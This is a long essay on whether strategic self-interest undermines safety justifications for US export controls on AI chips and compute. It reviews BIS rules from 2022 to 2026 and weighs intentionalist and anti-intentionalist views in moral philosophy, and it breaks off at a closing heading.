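# Whether strategic self-interest undermines safety justifications for unilateral AI controls

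## The controls, the reasons given for them, and what mixed motives means

A unilateral AI control is a restriction that one state places on foreigners' access to AI chips, computing power or models without the agreement of those restricted. The United States has imposed a series of them since October 2022, most of them aimed at China. On 19 November 2026 it added a rule limiting how much computing power Chinese companies can rent from data centres abroad that run on American chips. President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the same day, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported fresh friction over the chips.

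Supporters of a control often give it a safety justification, which is the claim that it is warranted because it lowers the risk of large-scale harm from AI. The same control can serve the state's strategic self-interest, meaning the commercial, technological or military advantage it gains or seeks over its rivals. Governments can want both, and the American government has said that it does. People dispute whether the advantage, or the wish for it, makes the control wrong or deprives the state of the right to impose it. The answer depends partly on what the controls do and on what officials have said they are for, which has been rather different at different times over four years.

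### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the rule. BIS (2026) stated in its announcement that the National Security Council and the Treasury had ordered and written the text.

The rule closes a gap in the earlier controls, which required an American supplier to get a licence to ship a top AI chip to Beijing but let a company in Beijing rent time on the same chip in Malaysia. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS said that selling computing capacity through a grid or cloud fell outside the export regulations. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014.

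BIS now controls the renting of chips by requiring licences for the chips themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the clearest account of how this works. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how much calculation a set of chips can do. About 570 chips would reach that limit if each had 21,000 units, the ceiling BIS set in January 2026 for chips it might let into China. That is a small cluster by the standards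 of companies that train leading models. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work across several sites that they run as one.

Data centres that already sell this much to such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the official reason for singling out these five countries is "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Department may use penalties such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

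BIS first gave a legal reason, that existing limits should not be "circumvented through remote computing arrangements". It also appealed to national security in general terms and stated that the United States leads the world in the technology. A sentence from the rule itself, quoted in Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, is more direct about the target. BIS wants to weaken the ability of "companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. The sentence refers to companies and model training in general and does not mention armies or weapons.

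### Four years of rules and reasons

The aim of staying ahead predates all the chip rules. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, set out four pillars of technology policy, including "protecting our technology advantages". Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, placed AI in one of three families of technology that would matter most over the coming decade, and said computing was driving both economic growth and military modernisation.

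Three weeks later, on 7 October 2022, BIS released the first of the large chip rules. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them. It also restricted what Americans could do in person to support certain Chinese chip factories. The official explanation was narrower than Sullivan's. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) quotes the government's aim of limiting China's "ability to both purchase and manufacture certain high-end chips used in military applications". When BIS tightened the rule a year later, it again gave a military reason. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) presents the changes as a way to keep China from getting the technologies it needs "to modernize its military capabilities".

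The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, was far wider. It would have sorted the world's countries into tiers and set licensing terms for each. It also contained a control on models. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes this control as covering the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models. Weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned in training, and the developer of a closed-weight model does not publish them.

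The reasons given for the controls also broadened. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned of dangers including powerful offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by trade lawyers, paraphrases the purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors. Yet the White House also said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails", a goal that concerns market share as much as danger. A senior official told Defense One (2025) more bluntly that American models were perhaps six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones, and so every minute counted.

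Nvidia, the largest American designer of AI chips, objected loudly, as did several allied governments. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Its reasons, as quoted by Kharon, a risk-research firm, were that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Both reasons concern harm to the United States, and neither is a denial that AI can be misused. BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule's provisions, including the classification for model weights, only in a rule of November 2026. American controls of this kind therefore now apply to chips and computing power, and the one attempt to control models directly never came into use.

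Between those two dates BIS loosened a restriction. From 15 January 2026 it would judge applications to export chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 to China on their merits, rather than presume refusal. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opens with "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority" and the benefits of American leadership in AI. Its conditions also openly favour the United States. An exporter must show that the sale would not delay any order from an American customer, and total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter ships to customers in the United States. BIS said these terms would keep China's computing capability from overtaking America's. For security, a laboratory in the United States must also test the chips, and the buyer must screen remote users.

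### Three kinds of reason

These texts contain three distinct claims, and it helps to keep them apart, because they stand in different relations to self-interest.

One reason given for the controls is that they prevent catastrophic misuse by keeping very capable AI from people who would use it to do large-scale harm. This is a safety justification in the full sense, and people in every country have reason to care about it. The government made this argument in January 2025, alongside others, but it is hard to find in the other texts. The January 2026 preamble doesn't include it, and BIS's November 2026 announcement mentions only technology "exploited in ways that threaten U.S. national security", which could cover almost any danger. Johnson, a reporter, links the November rule to growing concern about hacking and bioweapon design, but doesn't quote an official making that link. The larger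 fears, of an engineered pandemic or an AI system that its makers can no longer control, have entered the debate about chips mainly through safety researchers and advocacy groups, who support controls for reasons that officials have seldom put first.

The 2022 and 2023 rules rest on a different claim, that they deny a rival military capability. This claim is harder to classify as safety or self-interest. If a less capable Chinese military makes a terrible war less likely, the control reduces large-scale harm and is partly justified by safety. But weakening a rival's forces also gives the state that does it a military advantage, so it counts as strategic self-interest by definition. Whether the control serves both aims depends on facts about deterrence and escalation that export regulations don't establish.

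Another reason is technological leadership, which appears self-interested, and officials have not disguised that. Some who favour it would add that a lead is itself a safeguard, since the leading country can proceed more carefully. Leadership is also the most flexible of the three reasons. Officials used it in January 2025 to justify restricting chips almost everywhere, and twelve months later to justify selling some of them to China. A reason that supports both a restriction and its relaxation does little to show that either was necessary, and explaining why one rule was chosen over another requires a more specific reason.

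### Why a control is more than a refusal to sell

American chip controls need more justification than a shopkeeper's refusal to serve someone, which usually concerns only the shop's own goods. Most of the chips in question are made in Asia, and the United States controls their sale through the foreign direct product rule. This rule applies American export law to foreign-made items that derive from American technology in specified ways.

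The October 2022 measures included new rules of this type, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Implements New Chinese Supercomputer and Semiconductor Manufacturing Export Controls* (2022) explains. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) sets out the two tests in the version for advanced computing. To meet the product test, an item must be an advanced chip, or a computer or component of a listed kind. It must also be either the direct product of listed American technology or software, or the output of a foreign plant when the plant, or a major component of it, is itself such a product. The destination test concerns where the item is going, and since January 2025 any destination in the world has met it.

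Suppose a firm in one Asian country designs an AI chip, a factory in a second country makes it, and a local company in Brazil orders a thousand. No American takes part, and nothing passes through an American port. If a major piece of the factory's equipment derives from listed American technology, the chips still fall under American law, and since November 2026 the seller has needed an American licence to send them to Brazil.

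The Diffusion Rule would have applied the same reasoning to models. Weights above a set threshold would have come under American jurisdiction if they were trained abroad in a data centre built on controlled chips, and so would any version that a later user fine-tuned. The classification for weights is now gone, so that provision no longer has any effect. But BIS kept the worldwide reach of its chip controls when it dismantled the rest of the Diffusion Rule, and Morrison Foerster consider keeping that reach a major development in its own right.

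The remote access rule intrudes even further on other people's affairs. It applies when a data centre changes how it uses chips it already has, even if the current holder had no part in the original purchase. A Malaysian operator who wants to rent more capacity to a Chinese customer may have to ask Washington first. BIS put the rule into force on the day of publication, without giving operators a hearing beforehand, and is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

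A state that imposes a control withholds its own technology and also tells third parties, under threat of penalties, whom they may deal with. It then exercises power over people who never agreed to it, and whether it has the right to decide for them is a question that a plain refusal to sell hardly raises.

### What the controls cost

Chinese developers bear some of the burden, and the most concrete figures come from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which cites people familiar with the companies' plans. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI, another developer, planned to release its next flagship model in November 2026, then hoped for the end of the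 year, and may now have to wait until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

The sources for these figures are anonymous, and Moonshot's figure is a forecast that assumes a complete cut-off, which may not happen. Part of Z.AI's delay comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's measures against distillation, the practice of training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Those companies are protecting their products, and their measures fall outside the definition of a unilateral AI control. Chips were also short before the November rule. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions in July because demand had exceeded its computing power. Surging demand therefore contributed to the shortage, and export controls cannot explain all of it.

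Still, the controls clearly slow down companies that compete with American ones, and they threaten what The Business Times identifies as those companies' chief advantage, the ability to build competitive models much more cheaply. Some of the harm falls on users of those models and on data centre operators in countries that are not part of the rivalry. The controls need a justification because most of these people have done nothing to forfeit their access. The harm also raises the suspicion of self-interest, because American competitors gain when a company like Moonshot is delayed.

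### Intention, motive and the rest

Asking whether the gain matters requires a few distinctions that people often blur when they talk about "motives". An example without geopolitics can illustrate all of them. Suppose a baker is also her town's fire inspector. She discovers that the oven in the only other bakery could burn down the street, and she orders that bakery to close.

Her *intention* is what she plans to bring about by acting, either as an end or as a means to it. Her end is to prevent a fire on the street, and her means is closing the other bakery. She also knows that its customers will come to her, which is a *foreseen benefit*. That benefit is part of her intention only if she closes the bakery in order to get it. A rough test is to imagine that all those customers went to the next town instead. If she would feel that her plan had partly failed, she intended to gain them. Otherwise,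 she only foresaw that she would.

A *motive* is the underlying reason an agent finds an end attractive. She may want the street safe because she is fond of her neighbours, or because a fire would end her career as an inspector. Her intention is the same in both cases. People often use *mixed motives* more loosely, to mean acting for a safety reason and a self-interested reason at once, and this looser sense is the useful one for public policy. The baker has mixed motives in this sense if she signs the order both because of the danger and because of the extra trade.

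Two more terms concern the verdict on her order rather than her state of mind. *Permissibility* is whether an act is morally allowed, which is separate from whether the person deserves praise or blame for it. Someone could think the order was permissible and still think she was opportunistic in giving it. *Legitimacy*, as applied to states, is whether a state has the right to make and enforce a given decision. In the town, people might agree that the oven has to go but object to a competitor making that decision. Legitimacy also differs from whether people believe the decision-maker has it, since the townspeople could be wrong to accept or reject her authority.

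Unlike the baker, a government has no single mind. One department issued the November rule, two other bodies wrote it, and their officials may have wanted different things. "The state's intention" is best read as shorthand for the plan the responsible officials acted on, and the evidence for it is mostly what they wrote and did.

The other complication is that advantage can play different roles in the plan. Officials may only foresee it, as the baker foresees her new customers. They may want it for its own sake. Or they may want it as a means to safety, on the theory that a country with a comfortable lead has time to make its systems safe before it releases them. In this last case they fully intend the advantage, since means are part of an intention, but people outside the United States could share the end. BIS has written that policy must maintain technological superiority, which rules out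 the most innocent reading, that the advantage is a mere by-product. The official record leaves open whether officials want superiority as an end, as a means to safety, or as some blend that they have never had to sort out.

None of this settles whether any particular American rule is justified. That depends on how large the danger is, how much the rule reduces it and whether a gentler measure would work as well, and people who agree about ethics can disagree about all three. But suppose that the danger is grave, the control reduces it, and the burden on Moonshot's users and the Malaysian operator is proportionate. Would the control still be justified even though the state sought an advantage through it?

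## The view that a wrong intention can make a justified control impermissible

Intentionalists hold that a policy that would be acceptable if a state adopted it for a decent purpose can become wrong because the state adopts it for a bad one. Few of them think that a good purpose can make a bad policy acceptable. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, defends intentionalism against its main critics. He reports that most moral philosophers accepted it until about forty years before he wrote, and that it had since probably become a minority position. As an editor of *Ethics*, he had read submissions that dismissed it in a footnote.

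### The doctrine of double effect

The classic statement of the view is the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's account of killing in self-defence. Aquinas observed that a single act can have two effects, of which the agent intends only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a version that Joseph Mangan published in 1949. Under it, a person may do something that they foresee will have both a good and a bad effect, provided that four things are true together:

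1. The action is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

Plausible versions also require the person to look for less harmful ways to get the same result, so not intending the harm excuses very little by itself. A doctor who relieves a dying patient's pain with morphine that may hasten death could meet the conditions, but a doctor who gave a lethal dose for kidney stones could not, because the reason isn't serious enough.

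Traditional Catholic teaching absolutely forbids killing an innocent person as a means. A secular version can be milder, holding that a reason good enough to justify causing a harm as a side effect may not be good enough to justify causing the same harm as a means. Only something like the milder version is plausible for trade restrictions, since governments routinely burden people on purpose, for instance with fines and tariffs.

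Philosophers usually test the doctrine on two pilots. In McMahan's version, both fight in a just war, and both drop the same bombs on a military facility next to a children's hospital. The bombs destroy both buildings, the children die, and the just side wins. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees the children's deaths. The terror bomber wants the children dead because their deaths will frighten the enemy government into surrender. He aims at the facility only because its explosion will destroy the hospital. Many people judge that the tactical bomber may act if the facility matters enough, but that the terror bomber may not. The pilots' movements, the casualties and the outcome are identical, so the difference seems to lie in what each pilot intends.

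In *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, a doctoral thesis that argues against intentionalism, Markoč (2016) used a small online survey to check how common such judgments are. He asked about a "punitive" bomber who hits a legitimate target while secretly intending only to kill the civilians nearby. Of 50 respondents, 72% called the bombing impermissible. In another group, which Markoč warned not to confuse the act with the pilot's character or blameworthiness, 54% still called it impermissible. The difference suggests that some people in the first group were condemning the pilot rather than the act, though both groups were convenience samples.

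### McMahan's defence

Judith Jarvis Thomson, an influential critic of the doctrine, thought it led to absurd advice. If a pilot asks whether he may drop his bombs, it would be bizarre to tell him to work out which intention he would have and go ahead only if it is the decent one. Thomson held that the reasons for and against bombing are facts about the world that do not include the pilot's state of mind.

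McMahan agrees that nobody should decide what to do by inspecting her own intentions. Someone who is trying to act rightly usually has no settled intention to inspect until she has worked out what she may do. But a terror bomber who has already settled on his reason can sensibly ask whether he may bomb the facility *for that reason*. Thomson can agree that the reason does not justify killing children, and McMahan concludes that he may not act on it. Officials could ask the same kind of question. Although a committee drafting an export rule doesn't introspect, a member can ask whether it would be all right to pass the rule in order to keep another country poor, and her colleagues would understand the question.

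Frances Kamm raises a different objection, about the victims. She argues that the children in the hospital have no right that the pilot hold back merely because his reason is bad, since his reason doesn't change what happens to them. A Malaysian data centre operator is in a similar position, because a licence refusal harms him equally whether the US government acted out of concern about engineered pandemics or about market share.

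McMahan replies with Warren Quinn's 1989 argument that people's rights protect them more strongly against intended harm than against harm that is merely foreseen. Quinn was most troubled by agents who deliberately involve people in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose. He thought this needed a larger benefit to justify it, but he didn't think it was always wrong. McMahan devised the Altruistic Killer case to show that a right can depend on facts about the agent even when the victim has nothing to gain from it.

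In this case a murderer is about to kill an innocent man. A bystander could save the man only by shooting the murderer with a gun whose recoil would break several of the bystander's bones, an injury serious enough that he is not required to intervene. He is unusually altruistic and would normally accept the injury. But he knows that the man's organs could save several other people, so he decides to let the murder happen. Then he realises that the murderer may damage the organs. He therefore shoots the man in the head himself, and the recoil breaks his bones.

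The man would have died at the same time anyway, so the shot didn't make his fate worse. Yet the shooting seems wrong. Thomson and Kamm both think that killing is often worse than letting die, and McMahan argues that they must condemn the shot on that ground. If they do, they accept that a fact about the agent can decide whether an act is permissible even when it makes no difference to the victim, so they can't dismiss intention because it makes no such difference.

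This argument from consistency works only against people who already think that killing is worse than letting die. A consequentialist can reject both distinctions. The argument also answers an objection to Quinn's claim without showing that the claim is true. McMahan concedes that he might leave intention out if he were designing morality from scratch. He defends its role because it gives a simple explanation of many firm convictions, above all that terrorism differs from just war, while the alternatives explain them awkwardly. This defense has less force for chip exports, about which most people have no firm convictions.

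### When doing nothing would be a disaster

The critics also give examples in which someone seems to act permissibly with a bad intention. Thomson's Alfred plans to hasten his dying wife's death by giving her what he believes is poison, but it is in fact the only cure. T. M. Scanlon imagines a woman who saves a man she hates, solely to stop his heir, her political opponent, from inheriting money to spend on his campaign. Surely Alfred may give his wife the cure and the woman may save the man.

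Liao (2012), in *Intentions and Moral Permissibility*, argues that the examples offered by Thomson, Kamm and Scanlon contain confounding factors, and that intentions can matter in cases without those factors. In the stories of Alfred and the rescuer, one such factor is that somebody dies if the agent does nothing. Readers may accept almost any motive for the act because they want the person to live.

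A fairer test would have low stakes. Suppose a landlady has the right to end a tenancy, and the tenant can easily find another flat. She ends it to punish him for reporting a broken boiler. Few people would object if she had ended it so that her son could move in. With no life at stake, her purpose does look like a reason against the act. A critic can say that the real harm is making other tenants afraid to complain, but the act still seems wrong if they never find out.

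High stakes confound our judgments about catastrophe prevention, as they do in Alfred's case. If a control really would prevent an engineered pandemic, it would be grotesque to give it up because officials also wanted market share. Most people would probably agree, but this would be poor evidence that intentions don't matter, since the stakes alone could explain their judgment.

An intentionalist can also agree with them without giving up the view. If a wrongful intention only raises the benefit that an act must bring, as it does on Quinn's account, preventing a large enough catastrophe will still justify the act. Markoč allows for a similar limit when he suggests that a ban on harming civilians as a means of ending a war might become harder to defend if keeping to it led to thousands of deaths.

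A bad intention is therefore most likely to make a control impermissible when the safety case is real but modest. A control that slightly lowers a small risk might be barely justified if a state adopts it for safety, but unjustified if the state adopts it to hold a rival down. A government that answers the intentionalist by pointing to the size of the danger has to show that the danger is large enough, which American officials have seldom tried to do.

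### Why the doctrine alone cannot condemn a control

The intentionalist's argument against an AI control needs three premises. The first is that the state intends to slow down its rival's AI. The second is that the state thereby intends something wrongful, either the slowdown itself or the end it serves. The third is that this wrongful intention is enough to make an otherwise justified control impermissible.

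The state intends the slowdown, since BIS stated that aim in the November 2026 rule. But the slowdown is a means to safety as much as to advantage. An official who fears engineered pandemics wants Moonshot to train weaker models later, because a model that doesn't exist can't help anyone make a pathogen. An official who wants American companies to stay ahead wants the same slowdown. Both would think the plan had partly failed if Moonshot found the computing power elsewhere.

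The doctrine distinguishes between the two bombers because they use different means, but the two officials use the same means, so an objection to the slowdown as a means applies to both or neither. If slowing down a company were too grave a harm ever to use as a means, the doctrine would forbid even controls imposed purely for safety. That is hard to believe, and the doctrine doesn't require it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the claim that intending harm as a means is wrong in itself as a misreading, since surgeons amputate limbs to save lives.

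The two purposes differ in how they involve Moonshot's customers. Suppose a user in Brazil would have chosen Moonshot's cheap model and now pays more for an American one. That loss does not serve the safety official's purpose, and the official would be just as happy if the user found a cheap, harmless Brazilian model. An official who wants sales for American companies needs the user to buy from them. In Quinn's terms, that official's plan works through the user's involvement, which gives the user an extra complaint, though a fairly weak one because the harm is a higher bill.

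For a more serious charge, the intentionalist has to object to the end for which the state wants the slowdown.

### Which ends would be wrongful

Scanlon expected intentionalists to say that the woman should have saved the man for the right reason. McMahan replies that they should claim only that people must not act for *wrongful* reasons, and many unadmirable reasons are not wrongful. Someone who refrains from stealing only because he is afraid of prison acts permissibly. So does the woman, since there is nothing wrong with limiting an opponent's campaign funds by acceptable means.

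The intention to stay ahead passes this test. A state that wants to keep its lead is like the woman who wants to keep her opponent short of money, and if the control is otherwise justified, its means are acceptable too. The comparison is imperfect because she only benefits the man, while a control leaves many people worse off.

A stricter intentionalist could therefore say that people act impermissibly unless the reasons they act on are enough to justify what they do. By this standard, a state that cared only about its lead would wrong the Malaysian operator, since wanting to be first doesn't entitle anyone to run a stranger's business. But the standard also condemns a judge who gives a deserved sentence only to win a promotion, because a promotion can't justify sending someone to prison. Many people would say the judge acted permissibly despite his bad motives. Anyone who agrees should prefer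 McMahan's standard, and will then find it hard to object to a state's aim of staying ahead.

It is harder to say whether profit is a wrong intention. The baker can innocently want more customers. But the town made her fire inspector to prevent fires, and she abuses that authority if she uses it to attract customers, even if the other oven really is dangerous. An official who shaped an export rule to enrich a company he hoped to join would abuse his authority in the same way.

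It is less clear whether national commercial gain is a wrong intention. Americans elect their government partly to make them better off, so an official who seeks that gain does not betray them. But the Malaysian operator never gave the US government authority over him for any purpose, and he has no reason to find its commercial aims more acceptable because a whole country shares them. One example of a rule with this kind of aim is the January 2026 condition that sales to China must not delay an American customer's order.

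Lasting dominance is the best candidate for a wrongful aim. A state that seeks it wants other countries to remain unable to refuse its terms, so their subjection is part of its aim. A state can want to stay ahead without wanting to subject others, just as a runner can want to win every race without wanting the other runners injured.

Aquinas's discussion of self-defence suggests why the difference could matter in practice. On one reading, he forbids people to make killing the attacker their guiding goal, because they would then use more violence than defence requires. Goals shape policies in a similar way. Officials who wanted safety would relax a control once a rival's models had good safeguards, whereas officials who wanted lasting dominance would keep it and might extend it to friendly countries that had begun to catch up.

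A critic can reply that the wrong then lies in the conduct the intention leads to. John Stuart Mill argued that when a tyrant pulls an enemy out of the sea to torture him, the rescue is only the first step of something far worse than letting him drown. Markoč similarly argues that a reason against a wrong is also a reason against the steps that facilitate it. If a control is the first step in subjugating other countries, the critic can condemn it on these grounds without treating the intention as a wrong in itself. Intentionalists can call lasting dominance wrongful more easily than any other end, but it is also the case where their opponents are most likely to agree that the control is impermissible.

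### Whether a state has an intention at all

Many officials shape a control, and it isn't obvious that the state has an intention that can be assessed. Enoch (2007), in *Intending, Foreseeing, and the State*, argues that the distinction between intending and foreseeing has no moral significance of its own when a state acts, even if it does elsewhere. He doesn't rule out that states have minds. A state might have one if that only requires ways of making decisions that stay fairly coherent over time, but presumably not if it requires conscious experience, which states probably lack.

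More damagingly, Enoch suspects that people often decide first whether a state is responsible for a harm and only then attribute an intention to it. In that case the intention is a conclusion of the moral argument and can't serve as a premise. Research by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that people show a similar bias when judging individuals, and are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally if they disapprove of it. Someone who dislikes chip controls may therefore sincerely attribute them to a wish for dominance, while a supporter attributes them only to caution.

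Other philosophers take the idea of a state's intention more literally. In *Group agency*, List and Pettit argue that group agents really exist over and above the individuals who compose them, and Pettit (2023) counts states as such agents. Pettit's earlier *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) describes a puzzle in which a group's decision doesn't match its members' views on the reasons for it. Three judges must decide on a retrial, which the law requires if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess. One judge finds only that the evidence was inadmissible, another finds only that the confession was forced, and the third finds neither. Two of the three vote for a retrial, though a majority rejects each ground for it.

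The same thing could happen with a chip control. Suppose one official supports it for safety and thinks commercial gain is no reason for it, while another supports it for commercial gain and thinks the safety fears are overblown. A third accepts neither reason and opposes the control. It passes two to one, although two of the three officials reject safety as a reason and two reject commercial gain. Counting votes therefore won't reveal what "the state" intended. If the officials had voted on each reason first and adopted the control only if a majority accepted at least one, they would not have adopted it.

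Group agency therefore helps the intentionalist most where a government has a procedure for settling on its reasons and keeping to them. The November 2026 rule had several authors, so it may not be such a case.

An intentionalist could instead look at the intentions of individual officials. In *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, Hosein defends the related distinction between doing harm and allowing it, and points out that people carry out a state's actions on its behalf. If intention matters when a person acts privately, it is not obvious why it should stop mattering when she acts for a state.

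But this view supports a narrower objection than a critic of the controls might want, because an official's wrong intention doesn't by itself deprive the United States of the right to impose a justified control. McMahan imagines a commander who must choose a pilot for a justified raid. One pilot has good intentions but would probably miss, and the other is highly skilled but would drop the bomb only to kill the children and spread terror. McMahan thinks the commander may send the skilled pilot, even though that pilot will act impermissibly, because commanders are generally responsible for their subordinates' actions but not for their subordinates' intentions. By the same reasoning, a president may approve a justified control that a cynical official drafted, even though the official's cynicism is wrong.

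Enoch mentions another option, from the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin: treating intentions more objectively, as the rationale for an action. He isn't sure what this means, but it has a fairly clear sense for regulations, because one can ask which purpose would explain a rule's terms without having to read officials' minds. However, this makes the intention a feature of the rule, which people who think intentions are irrelevant can assess just as well.

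### When either purpose would have been enough

Suppose that a state does have intentions, and that it wants both to prevent a catastrophe and to secure lasting dominance. Either aim alone would have led it to impose the same control. The standard examples are little help because philosophers usually give each agent a single purpose, as with Markoč's punitive bomber, who intends only to kill civilians. Markoč explains that an intentionalist can tell someone that they may do something for one reason but not for another. This leaves open whether a state may act for both kinds of reason at once.

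One test is whether the state would have imposed the control without the bad intention. Kamm (2025), in *Intention and Genocide*, considers how such a test might help to identify genocidal intent when an act was also part of a military defence, and discusses a problem with it. The test would certainly be unreliable if safety and dominance were each enough to motivate the control. The state would still have imposed the control without the wish for dominance, so the test suggests that it didn't intend dominance. The same reasoning suggests that it didn't intend safety, so the state would seem to have acted for neither purpose.

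This state appears to violate McMahan's principle that people must not act for wrongful reasons, since one of its reasons is wrongful. The strange remedy would be for the state to give up its wish for dominance and then impose the identical control. McMahan accepts a similar result for Alfred. He holds that Alfred may not give his wife the cure in order to kill her, but may give it with an acceptable intention and may even have a duty to do so. A more lenient intentionalist could say that an act is permissible if the agent has an acceptable reason that would have been enough on its own. This would permit the control for any state with a sincere and sufficient concern for safety, whatever else it wanted.

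The strict answer seems closer to what people think about the terror bomber. If he also wanted to destroy the facility, and would have bombed it for that reason alone, his wish to kill the children would still seem to count against the bombing. This may be partly because the wish would affect how he carried out the raid, since he might choose the hour when the hospital was fullest.

A state's purpose can shape the terms of a control. Officials who wanted safety and officials who wanted dominance might both restrict chips, but they would probably choose different exemptions and different conditions for lifting the restriction. If some terms serve only the wish for dominance, that wish has changed the rule, and the people burdened by those terms can object to them. If a concern for safety would have produced every term anyway, the strict intentionalist can still object, but the state could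 meet the objection by changing its intention and keeping the rule as written.

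## The view that only the justifiability of the rule counts

If a state changes its intention but keeps its rule, nobody under the rule gains anything. Moonshot waits just as long for computing power, and the Malaysian operator fills in the same licence application. Anti-intentionalists conclude that the intention did not make the rule right or wrong. They think a control is permissible if there are good enough reasons for it, whether or not those reasons motivated the officials who imposed it. In their view, an intention can matter only because of what it leads to.

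### Reasons as facts about the world

Thomson (1991) states the core of the view in *Self-Defense*, that the intention with which someone would do something is irrelevant to whether they may do it. Like the pilot deciding whether to drop his bombs, an official deciding whether to restrict chips should consider how large the danger is, how far the restriction would reduce it and who would bear the burden, all of which would be the same if a more ambitious official were deciding.

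Thomson derives this thesis from a broader one, that whether someone is at fault is irrelevant to whether they may act. Most people already accept half of it, since they agree that a person can do wrong through an innocent mistake. Thomson argues that a person can also be at fault without doing wrong. In her example, Alfred gives his wife a medicine that will cure her, believing it is poison. Thomson holds that he is gravely at fault but that his act is permissible. She suspects that people resist this conclusion because they think of morality as a set of instructions for being a good person, and so assume that an act must be wrong if it shows that someone is bad.

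She also considers the compromise that McMahan later defended, that Alfred may give the medicine but not *in order to kill*. Thomson grants that this could be true, though it would be odd advice. But some philosophers hold that an act is forbidden if doing it would in fact amount to doing something forbidden. Alfred would in fact be giving the medicine to kill, so on this principle the compromise would forbid him to give it at all. Thomson thinks the principle is mistaken, but she argues that anyone who accepts it must also accept that Alfred may give the medicine even in order to kill, because his wife needs it to live. Combined with the principle, the compromise would likewise forbid an ambitious government to impose a control that people need.

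Markoč agrees with Thomson's conclusion but thinks her argument from fault doesn't address what intentionalists claim. They hold that a bad intention makes an act wrong and also makes the agent blameworthy, not that the agent's fault makes the act wrong. Showing that fault doesn't make acts wrong therefore doesn't show that intentions don't.

### What the people affected can object to

Kamm starts from the premise that the people affected by an act have no right that the agent do it for the right reason. In her 2025 article on genocide, she tests this with a case of genocidal intent. Some soldiers are too lazy to set off a bomb that their country needs for its defence against unjust attackers. The bomb would also kill civilians, though not a disproportionate number. The soldiers then learn that these civilians make up a large part of an ethnic group they want to destroy, and they set off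 the bomb solely for that purpose, using national defence as a pretext. Kamm argues that the bombing is still permissible and should not be a crime, because the country needs it and the civilian toll is proportionate.

If she is right about the soldiers, the same conclusion should hold for chip controls, where the suspected motives are far milder. Even a critic who proved that safety was a pretext would still have to show that the control was unnecessary or too harmful before concluding that it was wrong.

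Many readers will reject Kamm's verdict on the soldiers, and her argument may not persuade them. She reasons that a bad intention doesn't remove any of the features that make an act permissible. Markoč points out that an intentionalist can agree with this. Intentionalists claim that the bad intention is a further feature, which outweighs the others, whereas Kamm assumes that it isn't a further feature.

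Another of Kamm's examples is more persuasive, because it shows how much an anti-intentionalist can condemn without mentioning intentions. A state drops a military strategy that would have spared an ethnic group and adopts one that is no more effective but destroys part of it. The switch is evidence of a genocidal aim, but Kamm observes that it is also wrong for a simpler reason, because the additional deaths were unnecessary. Similarly, suppose a government can choose between two chip rules that would reduce the danger equally, and it picks the wider one because it hurts more competitors. An operator caught only by the wider rule can point to the narrower one without having to prove anything about the government's ambitions.

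Kamm once required slightly more than this. *War for the Wrong Reasons* (Blum and Goldberg, 2014) summarises her earlier view that a state may start a war for a bad reason if the war will achieve a just cause, the state knows this, and the state would not otherwise fight. *Ends, Means, Side-Effects, and Beyond* (Enoch, 2006) illustrates the last requirement with a man who buys a car partly because it is cheap. Paying a low price isn't his aim, but he would have refused to pay a high one. Similarly, a government could use a control to gain market share but drop the control if it stopped reducing danger. For Enoch, this affects how much blame the government deserves, not whether it may act. Kamm now seems to take a similar view, since her defence of the lazy soldiers' act doesn't depend on any such condition.

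### Deciding what to do and judging how someone decided

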